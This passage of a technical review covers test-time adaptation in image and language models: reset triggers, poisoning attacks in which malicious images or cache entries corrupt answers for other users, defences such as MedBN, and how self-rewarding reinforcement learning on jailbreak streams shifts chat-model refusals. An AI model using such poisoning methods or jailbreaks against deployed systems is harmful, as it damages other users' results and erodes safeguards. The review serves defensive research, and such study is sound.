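Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, keeps RDumb's loss but resets when the predictions change unusually fast. One version tracks the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy H, and resets when

|H − μ| / σ > k

The other version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current class probabilities have moved from a reference based on earlier ones. A full reset restores everything, while a soft reset moves the weights part of the way back:

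θ ← λθ⁰ + (1 − λ)θ

Here λ is the fraction of the distance to cover. On CCC-Medium streams of a million images, RDumb averaged 41.6 per cent accuracy. Full resets reached 44.2 per cent when triggered by entropy and 43.8 when triggered by divergence. Soft resets reached 41.7 under either trigger, about the same as RDumb. Accuracy also depended on the threshold, with 44.2 per cent at k = 2.5 and 42.8 at k = 3.

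Because the test uses an absolute value, a sudden rise in entropy triggers a reset as readily as a fall. Fog turning into snow can therefore trigger one even when the classifier is undamaged. That may still be a good time to reset, but the trigger alone doesn't show that the classifier has collapsed.

#### Two models and two averages

After a reset, a classifier has to predict with its original weights while it readapts. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (St-Aubin and Shelhamer, 2026) reduces this problem by pairing a large model with a smaller one. If one model fails, the system relies more on the other and resets only the failing one. Pairing a vision transformer with a ResNet-50 takes about 25 per cent more computation per prediction than using the transformer alone. Even before adaptation, the pair scored 46.1 per cent on severely corrupted images, compared with 40.4 per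 cent for the transformer.

Each model's weight depends on a reliability score from 0 to 1. The score is high only when the model's individual predictions are confident and cover many classes across the batch. For a batch of 256 images, the score is 1 if the model confidently assigns each image to a different class and about 0.06 if it confidently assigns them all to the same class.

The system converts each score to a logarithmic scale and keeps a fast and a slow moving average of it. It resets a model when

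(slow average − fast average) / noise > δ

where noise is the running standard deviation of the score and δ is a threshold. Suppose the converted score has been steady at 1 and drops to 0. If the fast average gives the newest value half the weight and the slow one gives it a tenth, they fall to 0.5 and 0.9, leaving a gap of 0.4. If the score normally varies by 0.1, that gap is four times the noise. In a slow decline both averages fall together and the gap may stay small.

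St-Aubin and Shelhamer compared reset rules using the same pair of models and three underlying methods of adaptation, on streams of 750,000 images.

| Reset rule | Tent | ETA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 55.5 | not reported |
| Every 1,000 steps (RDumb) | 51.7 | 58.9 | 56.5 |
| Low average entropy (SAR) | 52.9 | not reported | 52.5 |
| Adaptive and selective reset | 54.4 | 55.8 | not reported |
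| Fast and slow averages | 54.5 | 59.8 | 56.2 |
| Random times, same number as the row above | 51.6 | 58.5 | 51.9 |

*Average accuracy of the pair in per cent. Without adaptation it scored 45.9.*

St-Aubin and Shelhamer's rule is the most consistent, but RDumb's simple schedule is slightly ahead in one column and within a point in another. The adaptive and selective reset did well with Tent and poorly with ETA. For the vision transformer adapting alone with ETA, its accuracy was 37.1 per cent, against 52.4 with no resets, and varied widely with the order of the corruptions. St-Aubin and Shelhamer used the published thresholds, so a trigger that works in one set-up may need retuning in another. Their streams were only a tenth as long as a CCC run.

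### Too early or too late

A reset discards useful adaptation along with the errors. Press and colleagues tested different reset intervals on corruptions they had set aside for tuning. Resetting every 125 steps gave 42.1 per cent accuracy, every 500 steps 46.0, every 1,000 steps 46.7 and every 2,000 steps 46.4. ETA takes about 200 steps to reach peak accuracy on a new corruption, so a reset every 125 steps always interrupts it. After the peak, its accuracy falls more slowly than it rose, so resetting a little too late lowers accuracy less than resetting much too early.

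MEMO is the extreme case of resetting, since it restores the weights after adapting to each image. This prevents collapse over a stream but also stops MEMO from accumulating anything useful. In the test on images sorted by class, it scored 39.1 per cent with a vision transformer, while SAR scored 58.0. MEMO was also far slower, needing more than 15 hours for 50,000 images, because it processes 64 altered copies of each one.

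The best interval between resets depends on how fast conditions change. In Mishra's tests, resets triggered by entropy beat RDumb's fixed schedule by 5.7 points when corruptions changed fastest and by 0.5 when they changed slowest. When Lim and colleagues made the length of each corruption unpredictable on a Hard stream, adding the fixed schedule to ROID lowered its accuracy from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent.

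How well the trigger works also depends on the network. Under Tent, the vision transformer collapsed abruptly, and the fast and slow averages detected the collapse. The ResNet-50 declined gradually and the trigger fired late, so resetting every 1,000 steps did better, with 42.0 per cent against 38.8.

False alarms do less harm than one might expect. When Lim and colleagues made their trigger more sensitive, it sometimes reset a classifier that was adapting correctly, yet accuracy improved. They attribute the improvement to the extra resets, which interrupted biased updates before they accumulated. However, their scheme usually resets only some layers, so a false alarm discards less of the classifier's adaptation than it would under RDumb.

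### Betting on whether anything has changed

All these methods adapt whether or not adaptation is needed. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces a method that uses a statistical test to set how strongly it adapts. The method also aims to give entropy the same distribution as on ordinary images, rather than making it as low as possible.

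Before deployment, the operator runs the original classifier on unlabelled images from the training conditions and records the entropy of each prediction. During deployment, the method ranks the entropy of each new prediction against those records on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank, u, of 0.9 means the new prediction is less certain than 90 per cent of the recorded predictions. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5.

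The method then bets imaginary money that u will be above or below 0.5. It starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after every image:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + ε(u − 0.5)]

The method must choose a stake ε between −2 and 2 before the new u is known. With ε = 1, a u of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a u of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If nothing has changed, the expected multiplier is exactly 1 for any stake, so steady growth in wealth is evidence of a change. After each bet, a gradient step moves ε towards values that would have produced more wealth.

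By Ville's inequality, if conditions have not changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long the stream runs. In practice this bound is approximate, because the operator estimates the distribution of entropy under normal conditions from a finite sample.

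The alarm does not switch adaptation on. The size of each update depends on the stake, through a target rank:

ũ = u − (ε/2)u(1 − u)

With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, the target is 0.855. The method looks up the entropy that corresponds to this rank and takes a gradient step towards it. When ε is 0, the target equals the current value and the weights don't change. When predictions become too confident, u tends to be low, ε turns negative and the target entropy rises, a correction that ordinary entropy minimisation lacks.

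On images with a single type of severe corruption, the method raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7 to 67.4 per cent, compared with 64.1 for EATA. With a ResNet-50, the two methods were almost equal, at 38.9 and 38.6 per cent. On clean images the method barely changed the weights, and it ran about as fast as Tent. It was comparable to strong existing methods on the longer streams in Bar and colleagues' tests, but those streams had 112,500 images, under 2 per cent of the length of a CCC run.

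The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't cover accuracy or detection. The bet checks only whether the average rank is 0.5, so it could miss a change that made half the predictions much more certain and the other half much less certain. It would also miss a classifier that gave wrong answers with the usual spread of confidence. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the mix of classes might trigger it even when the images themselves look the same as before.

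### How far the weights can move, and what that limits

A fixed schedule does guarantee a limit on distance. Let θ₀ be the original weights, and suppose that no step moves them by more than d. After n steps since the last reset, the distance from the original can't exceed the sum of the individual moves:

‖θₙ − θ₀‖ ≤ ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ + ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + … + ‖θₙ − θₙ₋₁‖ ≤ nd

Since n never exceeds the interval T, the distance never exceeds Td.

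Ordinary gradient descent does not guarantee a maximum step length d, because one strange image can produce a huge gradient. The operator has to cap, or clip, the gradient. In one of Niu and colleagues' tests on a vision transformer, the learning rate was 0.001 and the gradient's length was capped at 0.1. The optimiser's momentum was 0.9, so each step carried over nine-tenths of the previous one, which can make a step up to ten times longer. That gives d = 0.001 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.001. With RDumb's interval of 1,000 steps, the weights can move at most Td = 1 between resets. In that test, a cap this low prevented collapse but left the classifier only marginally better than an unadapted one.

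The newer resets weaken or lose this guarantee. With a soft reset that halves the distance every T steps, the distance can approach 2Td. A selective reset may let the early layers drift indefinitely. A triggered reset sets no limit if the trigger never fires, unless the operator adds a maximum interval between resets.

A firm limit on how far the weights can move does not by itself limit how much the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w, computes a score of 1,000w, and answers "cat" when the score is positive. At w = 0.001 the score is 1. Moving w by −0.002 changes the score to −1 and reverses the answer. If the score were w itself and w started at 1, the same move would leave the answer unchanged.

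To turn a limit on distance into a limit on behaviour, the operator also needs a number K such that moving the weights by a distance r changes no class's score by more than Kr. Since the weights move at most Td, each score changes by at most KTd, and an image is sure to keep its label if the leading class is ahead by more than 2KTd. For a large network, any provable K is likely to be too big for this guarantee to be useful, and even a smaller K would not protect images near a decision boundary.

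RDumb first resets a model after 1,000 steps, which would have been too late in two experiments. In one of Niu and colleagues' runs on severe noise, a ResNet-50 began to collapse after about 120 batches. St-Aubin and Shelhamer used Tent to adapt ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network, for about 780 steps on each type of corruption. Its final accuracy on snow, frost, fog and elastic distortion was between 3.3 and 9.2 per cent.

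### Would these methods preserve refusals?

The papers on these methods report accuracy, and Bar and colleagues also report how well confidence matches accuracy. None reports a test of refusals or any other safety behaviour.

The reset triggers may not carry over to language models. They respond to very low entropy, predictions concentrated in a few classes, or a sudden change in either, but a language model's refusals could slowly weaken without any of these happening. EATA's anchor protects weights that matter for a sample of ordinary inputs. If that sample contained no harmful requests, a weight that matters mainly for refusing them could look unimportant.

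A full reset on a fixed schedule restores the tested weights, and with them whatever refusals the original model had, even if nobody noticed that those refusals had weakened. The interval would need a different justification, because Press and colleagues chose 1,000 steps for the best average accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. An operator who considered one dangerous answer much worse than several wrong labels might reset more often. In Press and colleagues' tests, resetting eight times as often lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points.

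## Poisoned test data and poisoned caches in image models

Researchers designed resets and anchors for errors that accumulate by accident, but an attacker can also cause such errors deliberately by sending an adapting classifier images chosen to damage it. This is called poisoning, and it mostly harms other users, because adapting to a malicious image can change the answers the classifier gives them for ordinary photographs. If the classifier had fixed weights and treated each image separately, a malicious image could only spoil the answer given to whoever sent it.

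### How one image changes the answer for another

Tent and many of its successors recompute the mean and standard deviation of each channel from the current batch, so every image in the batch affects how the network processes the others.

Suppose five users each send one image, and the images have the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on some channel. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the last image gets a normalised value of (6 − 4)/1.4, or about 1.4, which is well above average. Now the first user replaces their image with one that has a value of 52. The mean rises to 14 and the standard deviation to about 19, and the last image, though unchanged, gets (6 − 14)/19, or about −0.4. A feature that registered as strong now registers as weaker than average. The median of the five values moves only from 4 to 5.

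These methods also carry their weights over from one batch to the next, so a gradient step on a batch that contains malicious images changes γ and β for every later batch. Damage through the statistics is immediate, but it ends with the batch if the system recalculates them for each one. Tent by default makes its predictions before it updates the weights, so damage through the weights starts with the next batch and lasts until something reverses it.

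A vision transformer with layer normalisation normalises each image separately, so poisoned images can affect its predictions on other images only by changing its weights. Methods such as MEMO avoid the problem altogether by adapting to one image at a time and then restoring the weights. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) make this point about single-image methods in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, but add that these methods usually perform worse than methods that use batches.

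### What the attacker needs to know

Wu and colleagues assumed a very well-informed attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current weights and can see every other image in the batch. For attacks meant to cause as many errors as possible, the attacker also has the correct labels. The attacker does not need the training data or, in most of the experiments, to know which adaptation method is used. The attacker uses optimisation to search for images that will make the adapted model misclassify the rest of the batch.

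In a test on ImageNet-C at medium severity, 20 of the 200 images in each batch were malicious. The error rate on the other 180 rose from 47.8 to 79.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 that only recomputed its statistics, and from 45.5 to 75.0 per cent with Tent.

An attacker may instead want the model to give one particular image a particular wrong label. With ten malicious images in a batch of 200, this attack succeeded in at least 92.8 per cent of trials for each of six adaptation methods. Wu and colleagues also tried to hide the attack by penalising errors on the other benign images. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images per batch, this version still succeeded in more than 75 per cent of trials, while accuracy on the other benign images fell by about 2 percentage points. An operator who monitored average accuracy would probably not notice. A safety test that averages over many requests could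 likewise miss a change aimed at one of them.

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker without most of this knowledge. The attacker never sees the model's weights, architecture or answers, has no access to other users' images, and can't control when the malicious images arrive. But the attacker does know which adaptation method is used and has images similar to the model's training data, which is enough to train a substitute model and use it to prepare the malicious images.

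In the most striking result, ten malicious images cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 photographs from 76.2 to 41.8 per cent. The model used DUA, which updates running averages of μ and σ without taking gradient steps. In the tested configuration, the original statistics make up less than half of those averages after ten images, which helps explain why so few were needed. Tent held up better, losing 2.9 points of accuracy on clean images and 11.6 on images with reduced contrast when about a fifth of the incoming data was malicious.

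Ordinary images can repair some of the damage. On images with severe glass blur, an unadapted ResNet-18 scored 58.1 per cent. With DUA, it scored 66.2 per cent after 500 malicious images followed by 500 ordinary ones, but only 44.4 per cent when the ordinary images came first. Cong and colleagues concede that the model recovers, but they argue that a temporary loss of accuracy is enough to cause an accident. They give traffic-sign recognition in changing weather as an example of a task where classifiers adapt.

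#### More realistic attackers

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) thought in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that both these studies might exaggerate the danger. They objected that Wu and colleagues' attacker sees other people's images, and that Cong and colleagues' attacker delivers all the poison before adaptation begins. The second objection applies to Cong and colleagues' main experiment, but not to their tests with mixed streams.

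In Su and colleagues' version, the attacker knows the model's starting weights, which are often public, and sees the model's answers to the attacker's own images. The attacker uses those answers to keep a private copy of the model approximately matched to the real one. Malicious and benign batches alternate, and only benign images count towards the error rate.

| Method | No attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 50% malicious |
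|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 39.2 | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.9 | 21.3 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | not reported | not reported | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | not reported | not reported | 19.1 |

*Error in per cent on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, under the more damaging of Su and colleagues' two attacks.*

The unadapted model's error was 43.8 per cent. Tent therefore still reduced error when a tenth of the images were malicious, but not when a fifth were. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted model's error was 82.1 per cent, and Tent's was 78.0 per cent even when half the images were malicious. These averages don't show how well the methods would resist an attack on a single chosen image.

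CoTTA and ROID were barely affected, because CoTTA's slow-moving teacher and ROID's blending with the original weights both weaken the effect of a bad batch. Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. But their main tests gave the attacker some advantages, making half of all images malicious and allowing each pixel to change by up to 30 per cent of its full range. Wu and colleagues had also tested a limit of about 3 per cent, at which the changes are almost invisible. With 32 such images in a batch of 200, they still controlled the label of a chosen ImageNet-C image in nearly every trial.

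Su and colleagues' attacker still needs correct labels for the images used to make the poison. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*. Their attack came close to the best attacks that use labels and in some cases did better, with an error rate more than 4 per cent higher on CIFAR-10-C. They also found existing defences "almost ineffective", a much less reassuring conclusion than Su and colleagues'. Research on attacks against chosen inputs has also continued, for example in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026).

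### Filters, slower updates and medians

The simplest defence is to skip suspicious images. Several adaptation methods already ignore images that produce high-entropy predictions, which helps against attacks meant to make the model uncertain but does little against images that produce confident wrong answers. Su and colleagues added defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time and tested each combination against both kinds of attack.

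| Defences in use | Confident wrong answers | High-entropy answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Skip images with high entropy | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Also require agreement between altered copies of each image | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Also learn from a slow-moving teacher | 20.2 | 19.8 |

*Error in per cent on CIFAR-10-C with half of the images malicious, from Su and colleagues.*

With all three defences, error fell almost to the 19.7 per cent that Tent achieves without an attack. CoTTA's random restoration of weights, here set to 1 per cent at each step, cut the two error rates to 29.7 and 50.7 per cent when used alone, but added nothing to the other three defences. Su and colleagues did not tailor their attacks to the altered copies or the teacher, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

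Another reason to distrust filters is that malicious images can pass as reliable ones. In the tests reported in *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), malicious images tended to have low entropy and small gradients, which filters use as signs of a reliable image. They made up 20 per cent of each batch before filtering and at least 15 per cent of what remained afterwards.

Their own defence changes the normalisation layer. It replaces the mean μ with the median η, and measures the spread around that:

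η = median(z)

ρ² = mean of (z − η)²

Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move the mean of a channel's values across the batch by any amount, whereas the median stays between the smallest and largest honest values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

The proof covers only the centre. In the example with five users, the median is 5, but ρ still comes from a mean of squares, and the value of 52 raises it to 21. The last user's image therefore gets (6 − 5)/21, or about 0.05, which has the right sign again but is almost zero. Park and colleagues also tried taking the median of the deviations, which would give that image a value of 1. This strengthened the defence but substantially reduced accuracy, so they kept the mean for the spread.

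Even with this compromise, MedBN prevents much of the damage. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with 10 per cent of each batch malicious, attacks on a chosen image succeeded in 97.8 per cent of trials against a model that recomputed its statistics in the usual way, and in 0.4 per cent with MedBN. In attacks on the whole batch, MedBN reduced the error from 81.5 to 69.7 per cent. That is nearly all of the damage, because the error with MedBN was 69.6 per cent even without an attack, 3 points higher than the 66.6 per cent with the usual mean. MedBN was less effective on CIFAR-10-C with 20 per cent malicious, where the attack raised the error from about 15 per cent to 31.0 without MedBN and to 22.3 with it.

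The defence weakens as the number of malicious images grows, well before they reach the majority described in the theorem. On CIFAR-10-C, attacks on a chosen image succeeded in 7.1 per cent of trials with 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, and in 38.3 per cent with 80. Repeated attacks also do more damage. For Tent with MedBN, the error was 20.3 per cent when the attacker poisoned one batch after a series of clean ones, and 25.8 per cent when every batch contained malicious images. The median can limit how much each batch distorts the statistics, but the effects of bad gradient steps can still accumulate.

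Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the median and tried to make the malicious values similar to the benign ones. Against Tent with MedBN, this attack succeeded in 7.5 per cent of trials, compared with 18.4 per cent for their standard attack. That is encouraging, though it tests only one way of adapting the attack.

Other defences begin before deployment. Adversarial training, which trains the model on images altered to fool it, makes the model's statistics harder to disturb. Wu and colleagues found in tests on ImageNet-C that it cut the success rate of attacks on a chosen image by about 80 percentage points when 8 images in a batch were malicious. With 32 malicious images, the attacks still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. They then mixed the current batch's statistics with those from training, giving the training statistics 60 per cent of the weight. With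 an adversarially trained model and 20 malicious images, this reduced the success rate to about 20 per cent.

Cong and colleagues also found that adversarial training prevented the loss of accuracy under attack, but it made the model less accurate to begin with, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long. They tried three ways of cleaning the incoming images that need less computation (JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, and random resizing with padding), but none stopped the attack.

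### Storing examples instead of changing weights

A system can also adapt by storing examples. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Karmanov, Guan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the best-known version for images, the Training-free Dynamic Adapter (TDA), which is designed to avoid the heavy computation of earlier methods. TDA works alongside CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and short descriptions as vectors in the same space. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors for "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the closest.

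TDA leaves CLIP's weights alone and adds two caches. The positive cache holds the vectors of images that the model classified with high confidence, each with its pseudo-label. The negative cache holds images about which the model was less sure, with labels for the classes that should lose points when a similar image arrives. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the full score as

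score(x) = f W + A(f Qₚ) Lₚ − A(f Qₙ) Lₙ

Here f is the new image's vector and W contains the vectors of the class descriptions, so the first term is CLIP's ordinary score. Qₚ and Lₚ are the stored vectors and labels in the positive cache, and Qₙ and Lₙ those in the negative one. The function A turns similarity into a weight, usually with an exponential:

A(s) = α e^(−β(1 − s))

The similarity s is 1 for identical vectors. α sets how much the cache counts, and β sets how quickly a stored image's influence fades as s falls. With α = 2 and β = 5, a stored image with a similarity of 0.9 adds about 1.2 to the score for its class, while one with a similarity of 0.5 adds about 0.16.

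Each class has a limited number of slots. A new image goes into the slots for the class the model assigned to it, and when those are full, it replaces the entry with the highest entropy (*Towards Purified Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Over time the cache fills with the model's most confident examples.

### How a confident mistake stays in the cache

Suppose the cache has three slots for cats, holding entries from photographs of real cats with entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A photograph of a fox arrives, and CLIP gives it a 95 per cent probability of being a cat. The entropy of that prediction is about 0.2, so the fox's entry replaces the one with an entropy of 0.5.

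On its own, CLIP would narrowly classify a second, similar fox correctly, with scores of 4.5 for "fox" and 4.0 for "cat". But the stored fox has a similarity of 0.9 to the new one and raises the score for "cat" by 1.2, to 5.2. The system therefore outputs "cat", unless the slots for foxes already hold something just as similar.

Whether the stored fox leads to more mislabeled entries depends on how the system labels new ones. If it uses CLIP's unaided predictions, the stored fox can cause wrong answers but can't corrupt later labels. If it uses the combined score, the second fox may also enter the cache as a cat, and the two can then cause a third to be mislabeled. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) describes TDA as using its cache for "progressive pseudo-label refinement", which helps if the stored labels are right but spreads errors if they are wrong.

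Like entropy minimisation, the replacement rule also favours confident mistakes. Only an entry with lower entropy can replace the fox image, so if CLIP had classified it as a cat with 99.9 per cent confidence, it might have stayed in the cache indefinitely.

Recent work treats such errors as a central weakness of caches. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes poor results to caches that contain too few samples or incorrect ones. It instead proposes keeping one summary vector, or prototype, for each class and updating it with new images. *Towards Purified Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* adds steps to purify and refresh the cache, while *RADC* (2026) decides whether to admit an image based on how clearly it separates the classes and how uncertain its representation is. These methods all target accidental errors, and better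 accuracy on ordinary images is not evidence that they would stop an attacker.

A different kind of cache can be poisoned deliberately. Some text-to-image services save computation by reusing work from an earlier, similar prompt. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) demonstrates an attack called CachePoison, in which one user's prompts plant content that then appears in images made for others. The attacker needs no access to the training data.

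The attack reached more users when the cache was small, because the legitimate entry competing with the poisoned one was discarded sooner. It also worked better when the service discarded the oldest or least recently used entries than when it kept frequently used ones. But keeping frequently used entries may also protect a poisoned entry that matches many prompts, since it would be used often too.

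### Deleting an entry and undoing an update

One advantage of a cache is that the operator can remove a bad entry once someone has found it. Deleting the mislabelled fox immediately removes the 1.2 points it was adding to "cat" and leaves CLIP itself unchanged.

Subtracting a bad weight update doesn't work in the same way, because every later update started from the damaged weights. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each input. A malicious input of 8 moves it to 4, and an honest input of 2 then moves it to 3. Without the attack, the honest input would have moved it to 1. Subtracting the malicious step of 4 from the current weight gives −1, which is too low. To get the correct weight, the operator has to restore the weights saved before the attack and replay the honest inputs, which is possible only if those inputs were kept and can be told apart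 from the malicious ones.

A scheduled reset would clear the damage even if no one found the bad input. But RDumb resets only every 64,000 images, and ten images were enough to harm DUA.

Deletion from a cache can be incomplete as well. Removing the fox image doesn't restore the real cat image it displaced, and any later images mislabeled partly because of the fox keep their wrong labels until someone removes them too. An operator can trace those images only by recording which entries influenced each decision. Deletion is harder with prototypes, because a prototype is an average of many images and has no separate entry for each one. To remove one image, the operator needs a copy of its vector and a record of how much it contributed to the average.

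Both repairs depend on knowing which input was bad, which the system's own measurements may not reveal. The fox has lower entropy than some of the genuine cats, so removing the most uncertain entries first would remove those cats before the fox. Finding the fox takes information from outside the model, such as the judgment of a person who looks at the photograph.

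## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Language models can also train on their own unchecked guesses. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and updates its weights to give that answer more often. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method for mathematics problems that come without solutions. Other researchers have since measured how this training affects a chat model's refusals.

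### From votes to weight updates

For each question, the model writes a batch of responses. A program extracts the final answer ŷᵢ from each one, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label y. The reward for response i is

R(ŷᵢ, y) = 1 if ŷᵢ = y, and 0 otherwise

The update then makes responses more likely if they scored above the average for that question, and less likely otherwise. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 responses for the vote but train on only 32 of them to save computation.

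Suppose 28 of the 64 responses give the answer 12, 20 give 15, and the remaining 16 give other numbers. The pseudo-label is 12. If the 32 training responses have the same proportions, 14 earn a reward of 1 and the average reward is 14/32, or about 0.44. The reward for each response that gives 12 is 0.56 above the average, and the reward for each of the others is 0.44 below it. If the correct answer is 15, the update makes the model less likely to give it.

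Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, without restoring the original weights, so the updates accumulated. The method resembles online learning in that respect, but they left learning from a continuous stream of new questions to future work.

This training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a broader set of 500 problems. Llama-3.1-8B went from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500. Gains were much smaller on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. The models had trained on the test questions without seeing the answers.

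### Why wrong votes can still teach

On AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37 per cent of questions at the start, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how scattered the wrong answers were. Suppose 6 of 32 responses agree on a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 25 each give a different wrong answer. The six wrongly get a reward and the correct response wrongly gets none, but the other 25 rightly get none.

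Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found a second reason. The model updates its weights on a whole batch of questions at once, and a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions. If each of 100 questions pushes the weights one unit in a shared, correct direction and one unit in a random direction, the correct pushes add up to 100 units and the random ones to only about 10. In all five models they tested, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error.

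Errors that share a direction don't cancel out. The update kept its direction when Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30 per cent of the true rewards, but not when they reversed the same share by a rule that favoured some response lengths over others. They expect self-generated labels to fail on, for example, widely held misconceptions. They did not test harmful requests, but refusing and complying are habits that apply across many prompts, so errors about when to refuse seem more likely to add up than errors in arithmetic.

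### What happened to refusals

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five small chat models, two Qwen and three Llama, with between half a billion and eight billion weights. A standard run took 250 training steps, with eight prompts per step and 64 votes per prompt. The mathematics problems came from the AMC, another American school competition. A separate model, LlamaGuard3-8B, judged whether responses to harmful requests were unsafe.

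The harmful requests came from three collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. JailbreakV-28k and WildJailbreak are general collections, while the Llama Artifacts were tuned against Llama-8B. In the mixed streams, three in every eight prompts were either harmful requests or harmless instructions from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

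| Model | Mathematics only | With harmless instructions | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27 → 24 | 27 → 38 | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22 → 21 | 22 → 25 | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-1B | 9 → 7 | 9 → 22 | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3B | 5 → 4 | 4 → 20 | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-8B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

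*Attack success rate in per cent before and after training, from Khattar and colleagues. The first two columns of results use JailbreakV-28k as the test; each of the others uses requests held out from the collection in the stream.*

After training on mathematics alone, 13 of the 15 attack success rates across the five models and three collections changed by three percentage points or less. The largest change was in Llama-3B's rate on WildJailbreak, which fell from 35 to 5 per cent.

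Harmless instructions raised the attack success rate in all five models, by between 2 and 16 points. This may be the most important result for an ordinary service, because the increase requires no attacker, only users making everyday requests. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models were rewarded for following instructions better and so became more willing to comply with any request. But the reward checks only whether responses end in the same way, not how well they follow instructions. The result also fits the older finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, whatever the data was meant to teach.

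Adding harmful requests to the stream mostly had the opposite effect, and attack success fell in 13 of 15 cases.

### Does training amplify whatever a model already does?

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whichever behaviour is already more common. If a model refuses most of the harmful requests in the stream, training should make it refuse more, and the same applies to compliance.

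The first half of this claim fits their results well. The attack success rate started below 50 per cent in 12 cases. It fell in 11 of them and stayed at 1 per cent in the other. The second half has much less support. Only three cases started above 50 per cent, all with the Llama Artifacts. Qwen-1.5B rose from 82 to 94 per cent, as the claim predicts. Llama-8B fell from 90 to 88 per cent, although it had little room to rise. Qwen-0.5B fell from about 75 per cent to zero.

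They attribute the imbalance to how the program counts votes. A response to a mathematics problem usually ends in a number, but the program also takes the last token (a word or part of a word) as the answer for other prompts. Refusals tend to end in stock phrases, so they agree with one another more often than harmful responses, which end in many different ways.

Suppose a model complies in 48 of 64 responses and refuses in 16. If 12 of the refusals end with the same word, and no more than six of the compliant responses share an ending, the refusals win the vote. Training then reinforces refusal even though the model complied three times as often. This could explain why Qwen-0.5B fell to zero, but not why Qwen-1.5B, which started only eight points higher, rose.

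If the explanation is right, the safety gain depends on a detail of the answer-extraction program. Khattar and colleagues tried another version, which gives every response without a number the same blank label. In preliminary tests, attack success on JailbreakV-28k fell further as the share of harmful prompts grew, but the pattern was not consistent across the two models and three collections.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) independently supports the idea that refusals are more uniform. It reports that aligned models produce refusals with low entropy and harmful responses with high entropy, and it uses this difference to strengthen refusals by rewarding confidence alone, with no safety labels. The method works only if the model is most confident when it refuses. Harmless instructions seem to have undone refusals in Khattar and colleagues' runs without any change to the reward.

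There are also reasons for some caution about their figures. The untrained models' attack success rates differed between experiments. Llama-1B's rate on the Llama Artifacts was 0 per cent in the mathematics-only experiment and 18 per cent in the experiment with harmful prompts, while Qwen-1.5B's was 76 per cent in one and 82 per cent in the other, so Qwen-1.5B's rise of 12 points is weak evidence of amplification. Llama-3B's rate on WildJailbreak fell further after training on mathematics alone, to 5 per cent, than after training that included WildJailbreak prompts, to 16 per cent.

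### The cost in mathematics

Every mixed stream reduced what the models gained in mathematics.

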